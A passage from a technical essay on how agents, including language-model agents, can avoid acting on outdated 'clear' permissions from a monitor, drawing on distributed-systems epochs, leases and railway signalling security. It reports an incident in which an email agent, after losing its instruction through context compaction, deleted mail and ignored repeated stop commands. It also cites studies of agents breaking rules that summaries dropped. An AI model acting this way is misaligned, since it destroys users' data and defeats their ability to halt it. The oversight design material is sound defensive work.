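A receiver that keeps its highest epoch only in memory loses it when it restarts. Suppose the agent's software crashes and restarts after receiving monitor B's "hold". If monitor A's "clear" arrives next, the agent has no earlier epoch to compare it with and accepts epoch 7.

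Raft servers save the current term and the candidate they voted for to durable storage before they answer a message. A server that forgot its vote could vote again in the same term and help elect a second leader.

Kleppmann describes a similar failure in Redlock, which normally uses five servers and grants a lock when a majority agree. Client 1 gets the lock from servers A, B and C. Server C crashes before saving the lock to disk, then restarts. Client 2 can now get the same lock from C, D and E, so both clients can hold it at once.

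Saving the epoch number to disk doesn't help if somebody later restores an older copy of the disk. Zhu and Wang's proofs assume that recovery never lowers an epoch, so the operator has to make sure it doesn't. This is a problem for the migration, because its backup exists so that the company can restore the database. Suppose the epoch in the database was 6 when the backup ran and is 9 when a bad batch destroys some records. Restoring the backup recovers the records but also sets the epoch back to 6, so the database would accept a delayed batch from epoch 7.

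If the company kept the epoch in a separate system, the database could no longer check it in the same transaction as the batch. It is simpler to keep the epoch in the database and also record the highest value outside it. After restoring the database, an engineer would set the epoch to 10 before allowing any more writes.

The server that issues epoch numbers can also start repeating old ones. Suppose it has reached 8 when its disk fails, and an engineer restores the previous night's copy, in which the latest epoch was 5. The next monitor gets number 6, and the agent refuses all its messages, including any "hold". If the agent already has a permission under epoch 8, it continues until its lease runs out. Two monitors later, the server issues number 8 again. The agent accepts the new monitor's messages, but it would also accept a delayed message from the earlier monitor with that number.

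Each refusal contains the highest epoch the receiver has seen, so the server can recover by skipping past that number. It should ask every receiver, because some may have seen higher epochs. Chubby prevents a related problem when it replaces a failed server. The replacement starts from a backup, collects newer updates from the working servers, and may vote only after it has processed a request that the current master is waiting to complete.

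Counters can also run out. A 16-bit counter has 65,536 values, so if the epoch rose once a minute, it would return to zero after about 45 days. Receivers would then refuse every new message as old. Chubby's counters have 64 bits, enough to last more than half a million years at a million increases per second.

### Authority epochs for AI agents

Software for AI agents seems to have few defences of this kind. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to withdraw them while an agent was running, let them expire, or audit whether the authority behind an action was still current.

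*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term *authorization decay* for permission that becomes stale, excessive or unclear as a task goes on. An expiry time only partly prevents this. A token may still be valid after its task is complete, and an action that was acceptable as the first step may not be as the fiftieth. But asking people to approve everything again is also risky, because they grow tired of it and grant broad permissions that the system remembers.

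*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, described earlier, addresses part of this problem with an *authority epoch*. The proposed system decides what an agent may do based on evidence that the agent can do it safely, within a limit set by the person or organisation the agent works for. The evidence must be valid and apply to current conditions. For example, tests of a trading agent in a calm market remain valid during a crash, but they no longer show that the agent can trade safely. The system may therefore reduce the agent's authority even though nobody has changed the agent or the policy.

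The epoch rises whenever the agent's overall authority changes. Suppose the agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41, and the order goes into a queue. The system then lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and the epoch rises to 42. A worker that checks the epoch rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. Without that check, the worker would treat everything in the queue as approved and submit the order.

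This is a blunt measure because one epoch covers everything the agent may do, so changing one limit also invalidates queued orders that the change doesn't affect. The epoch rises even when the agent gains authority. Zhu and Wang deal with a related problem, in which two separate authorities support the same worker. If one ends, their protocol lets the worker continue under the other, but only after a new authorisation that doesn't depend on the authority that ended.

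### An unchanged epoch and a withdrawn approval

The epoch can also miss changes that affect only one action. In another example from the proposal, a trading agent is allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, but one $8,000 order also needs clearance from the compliance department. The department clears the order, the system authorises it, and it goes into a queue. The department then withdraws its clearance.

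The agent may still place orders of up to $10,000, so its general authority is the same and the epoch doesn't rise. If the worker checks only the epoch, it submits an order that no longer has the necessary clearance. An unchanged epoch shows that the agent's general authority hasn't changed since the system approved the order, but not that the reasons for approving that order still hold.

The proposal therefore adds an optional second counter, the *authorization-basis version*, for the grounds of individual authorisations. It rises when those grounds change in a way that the designers have decided should require a new check:

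| Change | Authority epoch | Basis version |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence lowers the agent's order limit | Rises | Can also rise |
| The compliance department withdraws clearance for one order | Stays the same | Rises |
| The account runs short of money | Stays the same | Normally stays the same |

A shortage of money may make an order impossible, but it doesn't normally affect whether the agent has permission to place it.

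The designers could instead raise the epoch whenever anything changed, but then one withdrawn clearance would invalidate every order in the queue. With a separate counter, the system can run the basis check only on actions that need it. But if the compliance department withdraws its clearance in an email that nobody enters into the system, neither the epoch nor the counter rises.

The evidence for the proposal is limited. Its prototype rejected orders with an old epoch at a local gateway in front of a simulated broker. It did not implement the basis version and was not tested with real outside services. The gateway also has the weakness Kleppmann described. An order can pass the check and then become out of date on its way to the broker, and the gateway cannot stop it unless the broker takes part in the check.

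The migration could fail in the same way at its last step. Suppose an engineer approves deleting the old customer table and the agent prepares the command. The engineer then learns that the billing department still uses the table and withdraws the approval. The backup is healthy and the same monitor is in charge, so the epoch is still 9. If the database checks only the epoch, it deletes the table. To prevent this, the command must also identify the approval and its version, and the database must confirm, in the same transaction that deletes the table, that the approval is still in force.

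## Combining the defences in one acceptance rule

An agent can apply all of these defences in one short routine. The one below is for the database migration, but little of it is specific to databases. The agent accepts a "clear" only if its sender, scope, epoch, sequence number and expiry time all pass their checks. A "hold" takes effect as soon as the agent can read it, and only a newer "clear" that passes every check can lift it.

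```
saved on disk:   epoch, number       (from the newest genuine message)
kept in memory:  permission = none   (empty again after every start)

when a message m reaches the agent:
    genuine = the signature is valid, and m names this agent and this job
    newer   = m.epoch > epoch, or (m.epoch = epoch and m.number > number)

    if genuine and newer:
        if m.epoch > epoch: permission = none
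        save m.epoch and m.number as epoch and number

    if m is a "hold":
        permission = none
    if m is a "clear", genuine and newer, and now + clock error < m.expiry:
        permission = m.expiry

before each batch:
    if permission = none, or now + clock error + longest batch > permission:
        wait
    otherwise send the batch, labelled with epoch

when a batch reaches the database:
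    refuse it unless its epoch equals the one in the database's table
```

The clock error is the largest possible difference between the two clocks. If the clocks don't agree well enough, the agent can work out the expiry time from when it sent its request.

Only genuine messages change the saved numbers. If a forged "hold" could change them, an intruder could send one numbered 1,000,000, and the agent would then refuse every real "clear" as outdated.

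The agent loses its current permission when it receives a message with a new epoch, even if that message is an expired "clear". Otherwise the agent could keep working under the old monitor's permission but label its batches with the new monitor's epoch, and the database would accept them.

The sequence number has to be higher than the last one, but it doesn't have to be the next one. Each "clear" in the migration fully describes the state of the backup, so if no. 43 arrives and no. 42 never does, the agent has missed nothing it still needs. In a system where one message might set a speed limit and the next extend the route, skipping a message would not be safe, and the agent should hold when it finds a gap.

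The agent obeys a "hold" even if its epoch is too low. If an engineer restores the epoch server from an old copy and the server then gives the next monitor an epoch that is too low, the agent refuses that monitor's permissions but still obeys its "hold".

### Two old permissions, check by check

In the first case from earlier, the monitor sends "clear" no. 41 at 10:00:00, valid until 10:00:30. The backup fails at 10:00:20, the monitor sends "hold" no. 42 a second later, and the queue delivers no. 41 again at 10:00:25. In the second case, monitor B has taken over with epoch 8 and sent a "hold". Monitor A then resumes, tests the old disk and sends a "clear" under epoch 7.

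| Check | Second copy of "clear" no. 41 | Monitor A's "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Passes | Passes |
| Scope | Passes | Passes |
| Epoch | Passes | Fails, because 7 is below 8 |
| Sequence number | Fails, because 41 is below 42 | Not compared, because the monitors number their messages separately |
| Expiry | Passes, with five seconds left | Passes |

Each message fails only one check, so an agent that skipped that check would have resumed work without a usable backup. The other checks catch different mistakes. The tablet at Abermule would have failed the scope check, and the climb clearance from the datalink test service would have failed the sender check.

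Both cases are harder if the "hold" gets lost. In the first, the agent still refuses the copy of no. 41 because it has already accepted that number, but the original permission lasts until 10:00:30. In the second, the agent accepts monitor A's "clear", but the database refuses the resulting batch because monitor B raised the number in the table to 8 when it took over.

### Which defence covers which failure

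The next table shows what each defence achieves alone. The age check here happens only when a message arrives.

| Failure | Sequence number | Age check | Lease | Epoch number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold" lost | No | No | Limits the exposure | Only if the monitor also raises the epoch in the database |
| Old "clear" repeated | Yes | Only if the copy is too old | Limits the exposure | Only if the epoch has changed |
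| "Clear" delayed | Only if a newer message arrived first | Yes | Limits the exposure | Only if the epoch has changed |
| "Clear" arrives after a later "hold" | Yes | Only if the "clear" is too old | Limits the exposure | Only if the epoch has changed |
| Agent restarts and forgets its numbers | No | Only if the message is too old | Limits the exposure | Only if the database checks it |
| Monitor restarts and reuses its numbers | No | Only if the message is too old | Limits the exposure | Yes, if every start gets a new epoch |
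| New monitor takes over while the old one keeps sending | No | No | No, because the old monitor can renew it | Yes, once the agent or the database has the new number |

No single defence in the table handles every failure. The lease comes closest, but it only shortens the time an old permission can do harm, and it fails in the last row. Only the epoch number works there, but it does not protect against ordinary repetition within one epoch.

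If a monitor restarts and begins numbering its messages from 1 again, the agent refuses its permissions until the numbers catch up, which only causes a delay. But a delayed "clear" no. 50 from before the restart would also look newer than the "hold" no. 3 that the monitor has just sent. The monitor should therefore take a new epoch every time it starts.

### Emergency stops on European trains

Europe's train control system, ERTMS, has also used weaker checks for messages that stop a train. *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (de Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia, 2016) analyses the risks.

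The EuroRadio protocol protects the messages between a train and its radio block centre. To each normal message, the sender adds a *message authentication code* calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. Each normal message also has a timestamp, which works much like a sequence number because it only has to be higher than the last one. High-priority messages, such as emergency stops, had no authentication code in the version that de Ruiter and colleagues studied.

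They described the protocol in a formal language and analysed it with ProVerif, a program that tries to prove security properties automatically. ProVerif assumes that an attacker can read, block, change and send messages but cannot break the cryptography. Any property it proves holds in the model for any number of connections, but it can also report attacks that would not work.

In the model, a train sends three messages to the radio block centre, and the researchers recorded each sending and each receipt as an event. They then stated what should be true of those events:

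- Insertion: the train sent every message that the centre accepted.
- Replay: every acceptance corresponds to a separate sending, so one sending cannot account for two acceptances.
- Reordering: the centre accepts messages in the order in which the train sent them, even if the attacker blocks one of the three.
- Deletion: the second message that the centre accepts is the second one the train sent, and so on.

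A second model without authentication codes or timestamp checks represented the emergency messages. The results were as follows:

| Attack | Normal messages | Emergency messages |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a forged message | Prevented | Possible |
| Replaying an old message | Prevented | Possible |
| Reordering messages | Prevented | Possible |
| Deleting a message unnoticed | Possible | Possible |

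An attacker can delete a normal message unnoticed because the receiver accepts any higher timestamp. If messages arrive with timestamps 100 and 120, the receiver can't tell whether another was sent at 110. De Ruiter and colleagues recommended adding a counter, so that a gap in the count would reveal the missing message. Railways would need a new message format and a procedure for handling gaps.

The model represents only the order of events, not how long they take, so it doesn't show whether a train would notice that every message was ten minutes late. It also covers three messages in one direction, from the train to the centre, while movement authorities travel the other way. The researchers left longer, two-way exchanges for future work.

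The ProVerif analysis also showed that an attacker could redirect a train to another genuine radio block centre, because the specification did not require the train to check that it had reached the intended one. The researchers recommended that the train break off the connection if the centre's identity is wrong. But the train cannot always make this check, because it doesn't always have the right centre's identity in advance. An agent with several monitors has the same problem if it accepts any valid signature without checking that it comes from the monitor responsible for its job.

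### How serious the findings were

The researchers considered the problems "moderately security critical". They did not think railways needed to fix them immediately, but said designers and operators should know about them. They also noted that inserting data into the railway's radio traffic might be difficult, and called for more research on this.

A forged emergency stop would probably not cause a collision directly, but it could seriously disrupt traffic, especially if the attacker timed it well. If the train stopped somewhere without radio coverage, the control centre would not know why and could not cancel the order. The driver would have to follow special procedures until the train regained coverage.

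Deleting a genuine emergency stop is worse, because the train could then enter a dangerous stretch of track. Accepting emergency messages without a code doesn't help, since the message never arrives. Weak checks on a "hold" help only if some version of it gets through, such as one with a damaged signature.

The specification already included a partial remedy. A railway can set a time limit so that a train brakes if it receives no messages for that long. But according to de Ruiter and colleagues, the default was an infinite time limit and no reaction, much like design A, where the last message stands. A finite limit would detect a jammed radio but not the deletion of one message among many, because the timer measures only silence. Railways also have to give trains the locations of gaps in coverage, or the trains would brake there for no reason.

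### What later specifications changed

UNISIG, a group of signalling suppliers, has since revised the protocol. Version 4.0.0 of its *EuroRadio FIS* (2023) has six types of safety message, with no separate high-priority type, and requires an authentication code on data messages. If emergency stops now travel as ordinary data, an attacker can no longer forge them without the key. The change history gives no reason for removing the high-priority type, and equipment built to earlier versions may still accept high-priority messages.

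Two of the six types still have no code. One is the first message of a new connection, which the sender sends before the two sides have agreed on a key. The other ends a connection, and UNISIG argues that it needs no protection because ending the connection "impacts only on availability".

That is true only if losing the connection makes the train stop. If a railway keeps the default that de Ruiter and colleagues described, a disconnected train could continue as far as its movement authority allows, and no emergency stop could reach it until it reconnected. An AI agent can therefore safely accept from anybody a message that closes the channel only if it treats that message as a "hold" or has a short lease.

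Two ideas in the same specification would be useful for agents. The sender uses the receiver's identity to calculate the code but doesn't transmit that identity, so a message for one train fails the check on another. Each side also contributes a random number to a new key for every connection, so a message left over from an earlier connection will have the wrong code. The new key partly replaces an epoch number and doesn't require a stored counter.

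One of its rules would be dangerous to copy. Trains and centres check their long-term key's expiry only before they connect, so an established connection continues even if the key expires. This probably avoids stopping trains mid-journey. But an agent that checked its lease only at the start of the migration could work for hours after the lease had ended, so the rule above requires a check before every batch.

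UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023) adds a second layer of protection with TLS, the protocol that secures websites. Engineers can update this layer without having the safety functions approved again. It doesn't cover train control over GPRS, an older mobile data service. The 2026 *Migration Guideline* from Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, still refers to the 2023 version.

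Railway companies have also considered weaker checks for some signed messages. The ERTMS Users Group's *Recommended Security Measures Future TSI* (2023) proposes signatures for the data that balises send to passing trains, although nobody had yet worked out the technical details. It adds that trains might accept this data "for safety reasons" even if the signature is missing or invalid, but does not specify which data. It seems sensible to accept an unsigned speed restriction, but not an unsigned permission to go faster, because that would defeat the purpose of signing.

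### The price of an easy "hold"

Under the rule for the migration, anyone who can write to the queue can stop the agent, which is dangerous if stopping does harm. If the monitor renews the permission every 5 seconds, one forged "hold" stops work for up to 5 seconds. An intruder who sends a "hold" every second leaves the agent at most one second in five to start a batch, and an intruder who sends one immediately after each "clear" can stop it almost completely.

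The agent can also stop needlessly without an intruder. Suppose monitor A resumes after monitor B has taken over, detects that the old disk is broken and sends a "hold" every minute. The agent stops each time, although monitor B's backup is healthy. The agent should reply to an outdated "hold" with the current epoch number, so that monitor A can detect that it has been replaced.

One possible defence is a *rate limit*, under which the agent obeys at most three unsigned "holds" a minute and ignores the rest. But suppose an intruder sends three in the first three seconds of a minute, the backup fails at 10:00:20, and the genuine "hold" arrives a second later with a damaged signature. The agent treats it as unsigned, ignores it and keeps working until its lease runs out. Signed "holds" should never count towards the limit, because the intruder could then block every warning this way.

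An *alarm* doesn't delay the stop if the agent stops first and alerts an engineer afterwards. The agent might raise one after three unsigned "holds" in ten minutes. The intruder can still interrupt the work until somebody responds, and people may start to ignore alarms if many are false. The agent should not wait for an engineer to confirm a "hold" before stopping, because if that took four minutes, it could spend that time rewriting records without a backup.

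*Stronger authentication* would mean obeying a "hold" only if it has a valid signature. Checking a signature normally takes far less time than sending the message, so speed is a weak argument against requiring one. De Ruiter and colleagues recommended authentication codes for emergency messages and noted that the receiver can still check those first. They acknowledged that a key might become corrupted and suggested voice communication as a fallback.

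An agent usually has no such fallback. If the monitor's signing key expires at 10:00:19 and the backup fails a second later, an agent that requires a signature will ignore the "hold". The agent also has to obtain the correct key after every change of monitor, and that step can also fail when a warning matters.

An attacker can still stop an agent that uses authentication by cutting the link. Authentication is most useful when writing messages is easier than blocking them, which may well be true of a rented queue. A leaked password might let an intruder add messages but not interfere with the monitor's own.

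A reasonable compromise is to let both signed and unsigned "hold" messages stop the agent but give only the signed ones a lasting effect. The rule above partly does this, because an unsigned "hold" doesn't change the saved numbers. But an older "clear" that first reaches the agent after an unsigned "hold" can restart it, although the lease limits how long that "clear" lasts. A stricter agent would accept a "clear" only if it answered a question the agent asked after the "hold" arrived.

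With many agents, the company should probably check the scope of a "hold" as well. Otherwise one message sent to the wrong queue could stop agents whose backups are healthy.

### Testing the rule

The company can test the rule by recording a run, delivering its messages wrongly in a simulation, and checking what the agent does. Suppose the recording contains six messages with leases of 16 seconds:

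| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | "Clear" no. 1, valid until 16 s |
| 5 s | "Clear" no. 2, valid until 21 s |
| 9 s | The backup fails |
| 10 s | "Hold" no. 3 |
| 15 s | "Hold" no. 4 |
| 59 s | The backup is healthy again |
| 60 s | "Clear" no. 5, valid until 76 s |
| 65 s | "Clear" no. 6, valid until 81 s |

The monitor detects a failure within 2 seconds, and every batch has to finish before the lease ends. The stated window is therefore 2 + 16 = 18 seconds. The test makes three checks:

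1. No batch runs between 27 seconds, when the window ends, and 59 seconds, when the backup is healthy again.
2. After a signed "hold" arrives, the agent starts no batch until a "clear" with a higher number arrives.
3. If every message arrives promptly, the agent works before the failure and again after the repair.

The first check would be useless if the backup recovered within 18 seconds, because even a faulty rule could then pass. The third check is needed because an agent that refused every message would pass the other two.

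The channel can deliver any number of the six messages in any order. If it delivers *k* of them without duplicates, there are 6! / (6 − *k*)! possibilities:

| Messages delivered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible deliveries | 1 | 6 | 30 | 120 | 360 | 720 | 720 | 1,957 |

A computer can easily try all 1,957 deliveries. Letting one message arrive twice adds 30,336 cases. Restarting the agent once at every possible point in the original deliveries gives 11,743 cases.

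The simulation should deliver each message as early as its place in the delivery order allows. If "clear" no. 2 is delivered after "hold" no. 3, it arrives just after 10 seconds, with nearly 11 seconds left before it expires, so only its number shows that it is out of date. If the simulation waited until all six messages had been sent, no. 2 would already have expired, and the test would not reveal a missing number check.

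The company should also repeat the deliveries with extra waiting times, because changing the order isn't enough to test delays. For example, the simulation could lose both "holds" and deliver "clear" no. 2 at 20 seconds. An agent that wrongly counted its lease from receipt would then work until 36 seconds and fail the first check.

After a restart, an agent that reads its saved numbers from disk should pass every check. If the test also restores an old copy of the disk, the agent may accept "clear" no. 2 after "hold" no. 3 and fail the second check. It should still pass the first check, because the expiry time is in the message.

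The recording can't show what a restarted monitor would have sent, so the company has to run the actual monitor program against a simulated backup, restart the monitor at different moments, and check that it takes a new epoch and tests the backup before sending a "clear". To test a change of monitor, the company also needs a recording with messages from both monitors.

All the tests are worth rerunning with one check removed from the rule each time. If the agent still passes without the epoch check, for example, the recordings probably contain no change of monitor, so they don't test that part of the rule.

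This method soon becomes impractical for longer recordings. Ten messages can be delivered in 9,864,101 ways without duplicates, which is still manageable, but twenty can be delivered in more than six billion billion ways, so the company has to try a random sample of them.

In *Formal Analysis of the UNISIG Safety Application Intermediate Sub-Layer*, Basile, Fantechi and Rosadi used random sampling to test the protocol that neighbouring radio block centres use to hand over trains. Their simulation deleted, repeated, reordered and delayed messages far more often than a real network would. Before trusting a result, they confirmed that the fault in question occurred in more than a tenth of the runs.

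The combination of sequence numbers and time checks worked in almost all the situations they tested, but they also found some gaps in the specification:

- It did not cover what happens when the sequence number reaches its maximum and returns to zero. With the maximum set to 100, the receiver treated a correct message as an error in about 85% of runs.
- If one particular start-up message got lost, the receiving centre was stuck until the other centre requested a new connection.
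- One late message could count as two errors. The receiver rejected it, and the next message then seemed to have skipped a number. A connection designed to tolerate one error might therefore not survive one delay.

The migration rule accepts any higher number, so it avoids the third problem. It would have the first problem if its counters were too small, and a test that starts with the counter near its maximum would reveal this.

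Random testing can still miss rare failures. By their formula, Basile and colleagues needed about 166,000 runs to estimate the probability of each safety property to within half a percentage point. A failure that occurs once in a million runs would most likely not have appeared in them. For a short recording, trying every delivery ensures that no message order is missed, but it still covers only the delays and restarts that somebody thought to include.

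## When the receiver is a language model

Under the acceptance rule, the agent's software compares a few numbers, reads a clock and rejects any "clear" that fails a check. Many agents have no such software between the monitor and the language model, so the model receives the monitor's messages as text and has to work out from them whether it may start the next batch.

### A context full of old permissions

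A language model works from its *context*, which contains the user's instructions, the model's own earlier replies and the results of its tools. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual loop. The software runs the model, carries out the tool call the model requests, adds the call and its result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer context. If the model checks the monitor's status through a tool, every "clear" stays in the context, and nothing marks the old ones as out of date.

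In design A, the agent's software kept only the latest message it received, but a language model's context keeps them all. If the monitor renews a lease every 5 seconds, the context gains 720 "clears" an hour, and a single "hold" is one line among them. If a second copy of "clear" no. 41 arrives after "hold" no. 42, it appears below the "hold" and looks like the latest message. The model can compare the numbers, but it must do so correctly before every batch.

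### Using the latest of many updates

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested how well 39 models keep track of values that change. Each model read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". The researchers then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300.

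A monitor that renews its permission every 5 seconds sends 300 messages in 25 minutes. The test is harder than following one monitor, because the model has to track 46 categories at once. The errors are still worrying, because in 56% of them the model returned an earlier value from the right category, which is much like relying on an old "clear". More than 97% of all wrong answers in the study contained no sign of doubt.

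Newer models did not reliably do better. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all six levels into a score with a maximum of about 188:

| Model | Score for the latest value |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 170.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 137.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 131.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 124.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 120.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 118.6 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 22.0 |

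Claude 4.5 Opus scored far higher than the other models, but GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several years older. o1, which reasons at length before it answers, tied for the best score on the first value but had one of the worst scores on the latest.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found more progress on a simpler task, in which one variable changes repeatedly among unrelated lines. After 256 old values, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. The number of updates caused the errors, not the length of the text. In another test with 64 old values, GPT-4o and open models with around 70 billion parameters still made mistakes, but they made none on equally long prompts without updates.

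Newer models still failed when they had to work through a complicated history. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots in a warehouse, and asked what was in a given slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other answers were cut off at the length limit. When the researchers replaced the log with a short statement of the current state, both models answered all 40 correctly.

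A monitor that sends only "clear" and "hold" is closer to the simpler task. The harder task is a better comparison once the context also contains leases, epochs, a change of monitor and approvals that are later withdrawn. In a small side test, Opus 4.8 got 12 of 17 questions right when some operations took effect only if a later line confirmed them, and 16 of 17 when each line stated its effect directly.

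Repeating an old value also misled models. When Guo and colleagues repeated one shortly before the question, much like redelivering an old "clear", the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value 75% to 95% of the time. A reader could reasonably take an unexplained repeat as a change of mind. But even when the text said that the value was no longer current, moving that statement closer to the question raised the error rate from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o made no such errors in that test.

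The models had not lost the current value. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old answer, the researchers could usually still read the current value from the model's internal state. The problem lay in *attention*, the calculation that determines how much each part of the context influences the next word. Guo and colleagues explain it with a simplified model, in which the probability of copying a value equals the attention on it. If *k* old values have equal scores and the current value's score is higher by *g*, then

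probability of the current value = 1 / (1 + *k* × e^(−*g*))

If 64 old "clears" and one "hold" have equal scores, the "hold" wins only once in 65 times. To win half the time, its score must be higher by ln 64, or about 4.2. Real models have many layers and do not follow this formula exactly, but it shows how one new message can lose to many old ones.

Telling the model to ignore old messages does not work reliably. *Unable to Forget* (2025), a study of repeated updates, tried several instructions to forget previous values, and one that named particular items made the interference worse. *LEAPS* (2026) found that even the strongest models it tested fell short at tracking a changing state, and that performance dropped as the context grew. It tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, and told them not to write code. An agent allowed to write code could do better by running a program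 over its log, which would move the task out of the model.

### Judging how old a message is

A model computes only while software is running it. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could, in theory, estimate elapsed time from the amount of text it has generated, but it has no such measure between messages. If the software runs the model again after an hour, the model can detect the gap only from the context, such as from a timestamp.

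Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models use timestamps. They wrote 1,864 conversations in which an assistant had already looked something up, such as a share price or a published regulation, and the user then asked a question that depended on it. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. At least five people judged whether the assistant should look the information up again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases on which people largely agreed.

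They scored 18 models by averaging their success rates on cases that needed a new lookup and cases that did not, so guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%, and most looked things up more often whether or not they needed to. When a monitor's "clear" may be old, an unnecessary lookup is safer than a missed one, but more lookups in both kinds of case does not show that a model can tell when information is out of date.

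Neither stating the length of the gap nor adding a general reminder to consider elapsed time helped much. Longer instructions with examples clearly improved o3 and o4-mini, but not most of the other models. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases, so they seem to have mostly ignored the timing information. Training on similar examples raised the scores of small open models considerably.

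These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test measured agreement with people's preferences, not safety. There is little evidence on newer models. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models from four families how long their own tasks would take. Their estimates were 4 to 7 times too long, often minutes for tasks that took seconds. On pairs of tasks where the harder-sounding one was not the slower one, GPT-5 ranked only 18% of the pairs correctly. On multi-step tasks, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

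An agent should therefore use ordinary code, rather than its model, to check whether a "clear" is still recent enough and whether a batch will finish before the lease ends. Each check takes one line of code that reads a clock and subtracts.

### When a summary drops the "hold"

When a long task fills the context, the agent's software usually has the model summarise the work so far, then discards the old text and continues from the summary. This step is called *compaction*. The summary might turn a 14:00 "clear" into "the backup is healthy", with no time or expiry. It might also leave out a "hold" or a standing rule.

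In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries keep the rules an agent was given. In one set of tests, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the existing program in new code. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary was missing about one of them, and the tenth was missing about two.

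The agents kept the goal and their progress, partly because they could reread their files. For the two models with the largest contexts, forcing earlier compaction barely changed the task scores, so a company that checks only whether the agent finishes its work could miss the lost rules. The rebuilding tests covered only two programs, and another language model judged which rules had survived. But in real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries also dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

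Telling a language model to keep safety rules when it compresses text doesn't ensure that it will. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, given this instruction, retained 53% of the rules after one round of compression and 10% after five.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separated the effect of losing rules from the effect of shortening the context (compaction). Agents in its scenarios never broke the rules with the full context, or with a shortened one that still contained the rules. When the summary left the rules out, the agents broke them in 87% of runs. Compaction is therefore much less dangerous if something other than the summary preserves the rules.

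In February 2026, this kind of failure apparently happened to Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, software that runs AI agents with access to a user's accounts. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that she described the agent as "speedrun deleting" her inbox.

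Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The blogger Simon Willison describes screenshots in which she asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing, then at 18:01, 18:02 and 18:03 told it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail.

The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself, and nobody seems to have published an independent investigation. Windows Central reported that when another user on X suggested that instructions to "be proactive" were to blame, she replied that she had earlier deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Whatever the cause, her "ask first" rule existed only as text for the model to follow, and the agent could delete email without her confirmation. If the mail software itself had required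 her approval for each deletion, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

### Moving the decision into ordinary code

The remedy is to take the decision away from the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that the system should not treat the model as a trusted decision-maker, and should check each tool call when the agent makes it. In the migration, the company could divide the work as follows:

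1. A small program, the *gateway*, receives the monitor's messages and applies the acceptance rule. It stores the epoch, the sequence number and the lease. The messages never enter the context.
2. Before each run of the model, the gateway writes one current status into the context and removes the previous one.
3. The model proposes a batch. The gateway checks the lease again, attaches the epoch and sends the batch. Only the gateway has the database password.
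4. The database checks the epoch and any approval in the same transaction that rewrites the records.

The status could look like this:

```
checked at:      14:26:05
permission:      none, on hold since 14:20:07
reason:          latest backup incomplete
standing rule:   never change the payroll tables
```

This resembles the short statement of the current state that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 read without error. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) finds that an explicit record of the state is more reliable than a long context once the history passes a length that varies by model. The company would also have to check how any memory system the agent uses between sessions handles superseded facts. The same paper notes that one such system, A-Mem, never marks a note as superseded, while another, AriGraph, replaces the older fact.

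The gateway should leave the status out of the text to be summarised and add a new status afterwards. It should also leave out the standing rules and then copy them in word for word from a file. A poor summary can then still lose part of the plan, but not the rules.

Some old information stays in the context even after the gateway replaces the status, such as a sentence the model wrote at 14:10 saying "the backup is healthy, so I'll continue." The status can also change while the model is writing. Suppose the model reads a "clear" at 10:00:05 and takes 40 seconds to write the next batch. If a "hold" arrives at 10:00:21, the model's information is 24 seconds out of date when it submits the batch. The status helps the model plan, but because it can be out of date, the checks in steps 3 and 4 are still needed to protect the data.

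### What the model can still do

The model can still make decisions that depend on understanding the work. When a lease is about to end, it can stop at a natural break, such as after finishing all of one customer's records, so that no account is left half in the new layout. It can put off a long table rebuild, ask the monitor for a new "clear" and explain why it needs a longer one. During a "hold", it can prepare the next batch or write a report without touching the database.

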